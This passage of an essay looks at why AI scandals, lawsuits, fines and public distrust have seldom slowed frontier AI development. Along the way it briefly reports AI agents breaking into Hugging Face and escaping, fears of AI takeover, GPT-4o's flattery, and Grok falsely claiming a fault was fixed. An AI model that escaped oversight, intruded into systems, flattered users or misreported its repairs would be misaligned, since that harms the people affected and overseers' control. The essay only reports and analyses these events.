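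However, investors may have thought Anthropic could spare the time. Nolan also reports that rumours had spread the previous weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anyone who believed them had reason to think Anthropic was well ahead.

### Many victims can't make a developer pay

Allmendinger and colleagues found that in 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation, the company never disclosed that type of risk to investors. In most of these incidents, a user or an outsider had misused the AI system, for example to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The loss fell on victims such as Arup and rarely on the AI company, partly because platforms have legal protection for what other people post.

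Companies have changed more when someone could punish them. Meta stopped using face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved its $650 million settlement of an Illinois privacy case. Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

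But a legal claim doesn't guarantee a large effect. Families sued both Character.AI and OpenAI, and OpenAI later raised $122 billion. The break-ins fit this explanation even less well. Hugging Face had an obvious grievance, but its chief executive praised OpenAI's help, and OpenAI interrupted its research anyway.

### Most repairs don't interrupt training

The cases differ most in where the repair had to be made. Microsoft and xAI could change the released product, Microsoft by capping Sydney's conversations and xAI by deleting a line from Grok's instructions. The break-ins happened inside the laboratories, so OpenAI had to stop some of its research to make its systems safe.

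Google took six months to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, but it released new language models in the meantime. GPT-4o's flattery is a harder case because OpenAI had to correct it through training. It did so while preparing GPT-5, with no known delay. The effect on progress therefore depends on whether a company can keep working during the repair. OpenAI could not do so in July 2026 because the danger came from the research jobs themselves.

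Some companies don't repair the fault. Popchanovska and colleagues found denial among the responses in news reports, and note that it can protect a company's reputation while leaving the hazard in place. They didn't check whether companies did what they had announced. In January 2026 Grok's account posted that the failure behind its sexualised images had been fixed, but Grok kept making them.

### A company that stops expects rivals to carry on

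Google's managers began to rush in December 2022 because ChatGPT had made waiting look dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, giving competition as one reason. Even when Amodei announced the November delay, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the Associated Press reported.

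Yet Anthropic delayed its training without waiting for anyone else. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails the same day. But a rival gives up much less by supporting new rules than by matching the delay. Fear of competitors may shorten pauses more than it prevents them. Anthropic's six-week delay was short enough that a company a few months ahead could expect to keep some of its lead.

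### Expected profits are much larger than penalties

The legal limits on fines look high. The European Commission can fine very large platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher, for prohibited uses of AI.

OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion. If it took in that much every quarter, a 7% fine would be:

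**$6.7 billion × 4 × 7% ≈ $1.9 billion**

That is about 1.5% of what OpenAI raised in March, and a company that expects to dominate a huge market would pay it and carry on.

Smaller penalties can still end a product. Meta's $650 million settlement was less than 1% of its planned capital expenditure for 2025, but Meta gave up face recognition on Facebook while continuing its AI research.

This explanation also depends on expected profits. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter, and it can bear its legal costs because investors expect much better years. Character.AI shows what can happen to a company when investors don't expect that. If investors lost faith in AI profits for an unrelated reason, lawsuits that now look trivial could seriously threaten larger developers too.

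### People keep using AI they don't trust

Americans' worries about AI have barely changed since 2023, while their use of it has grown quickly. The first column of figures below comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the second from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Year | US adults more concerned than excited about AI | US adults who use ChatGPT |
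|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 44% |

Before 2026 the second question was whether people had ever used ChatGPT, so the last figure isn't strictly comparable. The change in wording is unlikely to explain an increase this large.

In the February 2026 survey, 49% of adults used a chatbot, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, and 2% said it was advancing too slowly. About six in ten had little confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

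Chatbot users and people who worry about AI could be mostly different groups, but they must overlap. Since 49% and 63% add up to 112%, at least 12% of adults both use chatbots and think AI is moving too fast. The true overlap is probably larger, because adults under 30 are especially likely to use AI and also the most likely to expect it to harm society.

Britain looks similar. Three in five people there are not fans of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*), but about half use AI every week (YouGov, *Britons are concerned about AI*).

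ChatGPT kept growing worldwide through the lawsuits and the break-ins. Its weekly users rose from more than 900 million in February 2026 to more than 1.2 billion by early December, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Paying users passed 100 million, compared with about 59 million individual and business customers in February. OpenAI's Adam Fry said in an interview that the last 200 million users had arrived in two months, as Schwartz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. That growth came after OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face break-in.

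Scandals may still have cost ChatGPT some users. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but was only approaching that number in late July 2026. Competition from other chatbots could also explain the delay. Half of American adults still don't use chatbots, and some of them may have stayed away because of what they had read, though the growth figures can't show how many.

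### Governments buy AI too

A government that depends on AI companies has a reason not to punish them. The US Defense Department announced its contract with xAI six days after Grok generated text praising Hitler, and the White House later pushed for federal workers to get Grok quickly. The Justice Department supported xAI's legal challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools.

Some agencies, however, kept Grok away from their staff, and the GSA's first deal with xAI collapsed. Government business can also hurt a developer, as it did Anthropic when the company refused to allow some military uses of Claude. And it cannot explain why the scandals of 2022 and 2023 had so little effect, since the large federal chatbot deals came later.

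### What to expect from the next scandal

The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction for the next scandal | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors watch the race | Shares fall most if the product looks worse than a rival's | A deep, lasting fall at a company that is clearly ahead |
| Victims can't make developers pay | Harm to society in general costs the developer almost nothing | Heavy losses without lawsuits, fines or lost customers |
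| Repairs don't interrupt training | A bad chatbot answer leaves the next model on schedule | A company delays training to fix a chatbot's manners |
| Rivals will carry on | Any pause is short, or competitors join it | The leading company stops alone for six months |
| Profits exceed penalties | Even a maximum fine leaves chip orders unchanged | A large developer cuts its orders and blames a fine |
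| People keep using AI | User numbers are rising again within months | A lasting fall in use across several chatbots |
| Governments are customers | Penalties come from states, courts or other countries | Washington cancels major contracts because of public harm |

### Perhaps no scandal has been bad enough

All these predictions assume that the next scandal will resemble the earlier ones. A much worse one, such as the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears, might have a far larger effect than any scandal so far.

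Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a harm may appear in a company's filings only once it is large relative to the company. Five companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, account for 76% of the incidents they matched to filings, and the harm from a single misleading answer is tiny next to the revenue of any of these three. Character.AI, by contrast, was small enough for its lawsuits to matter.

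The break-ins delayed training even though they injured nobody, while several deaths that families blame on chatbots haven't visibly delayed a frontier model. If there is a threshold at which a scandal delays development, it may depend more on whether developers believe they are losing control of their systems than on severity alone.

The past cases don't rule out a large effect from a scandal worse than any so far. Anyone who expects the effect to stay small is therefore assuming that future scandals will be no worse than past ones, and more capable AI agents make that assumption risky.

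### Costs that stay inside the company

A scandal could also slow progress in ways outsiders rarely see. Google held back LaMDA partly for fear of embarrassment, which Brin admitted only years later. Other companies may have dropped projects the public has never heard of.

Staff transfers are another effect that is hard to see from outside. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work before it began moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams, and their moves are indefinite. Amodei disclosed these numbers, but a company could make the same change without announcing it, and its accounts would not show it.

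OpenAI's monitoring gives a rough idea of how large such a cost could be. It adds about 20% to the compute that each monitored run needs. Suppose that OpenAI's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the computing power added worldwide each quarter. The extra wait for enough compute to do the same run is then:

**log 1.2 ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 0.2 years, or about ten weeks**

This would delay OpenAI's whole schedule once, rather than adding another ten weeks for every model. The delay to capabilities would probably be shorter, because OpenAI could take compute from other work and would keep improving its methods while it waited. Even a ten-week stop at every developer would be barely detectable on Epoch's index, so a delay of this size could easily go unnoticed.

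Some spending on safety would have happened without the scandals, though. Laboratories would need better security against thieves even if no agent had ever escaped, and customers will pay for agents that follow instructions. A model that a company withholds from the public can still help the company's researchers.

### Anger that builds up

A scandal that changes nothing at the time may still make a later law easier to pass. Deepfakes show how this can work. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act after the Taylor Swift images and again after Grok's, and Minnesota and the EU later banned some of the tools. In August 2026, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* reported that Americans disliked AI companies, thought the companies had too much influence over lawmakers, and wanted lawmakers to rein in AI.

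But Americans' overall concern about AI hasn't grown since 2023. According to Pew Research Center, the share who are more concerned than excited rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Concern among adults under 30 has kept rising, but worry about losing jobs to AI, which doesn't depend on scandals, is also rising.

The latest Pew figures are from June 2026, before the public learned of the break-ins. Navigator Research's more recent *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. A single month's change could be noise, but it doesn't look like growing anger.

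A small, determined group can still have an effect even when general opinion does not change. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more capable AI, and the speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Eleven days later, Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Nolan presents the proposal as partly a response to such critics. Anthropic's own trial of the idea lasts only 14 days per model.

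Public distrust of the government could also make new laws harder to pass. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Some of these people presumably want stricter rules, while others may doubt that any rules would work.

Even laws that only require companies to report incidents could have some effect. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But mine owners could reduce injuries without mining less coal, and AI developers might likewise become safer without slowing down. Slowing AI progress would require a different kind of law, such as Amodei's proposal to block the training of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities.

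### Scandals that speed up progress

Some scandals may have made companies move faster. After Bard's error, the analyst Gil Luria criticised Google for being late, and after the Gemini images, Ben Reitzes warned that rivals could gain. Such criticism gives managers a reason to spend more on the next model. But Google was already hurrying because of ChatGPT's success, so the scandals at most added to the pressure.

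Fear of AI can also bring new competitors into the field. Musk incorporated xAI in the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause. Anthropic's strategy has been to build frontier models in the hope of raising safety standards across the industry. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have recently broken with the company, and that some argue it has instead pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

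A scandal is most likely to speed up AI progress when it makes a company look weak. The break-ins instead made the models look dangerously capable, and OpenAI, already one of the leaders, responded by stopping some of its work.
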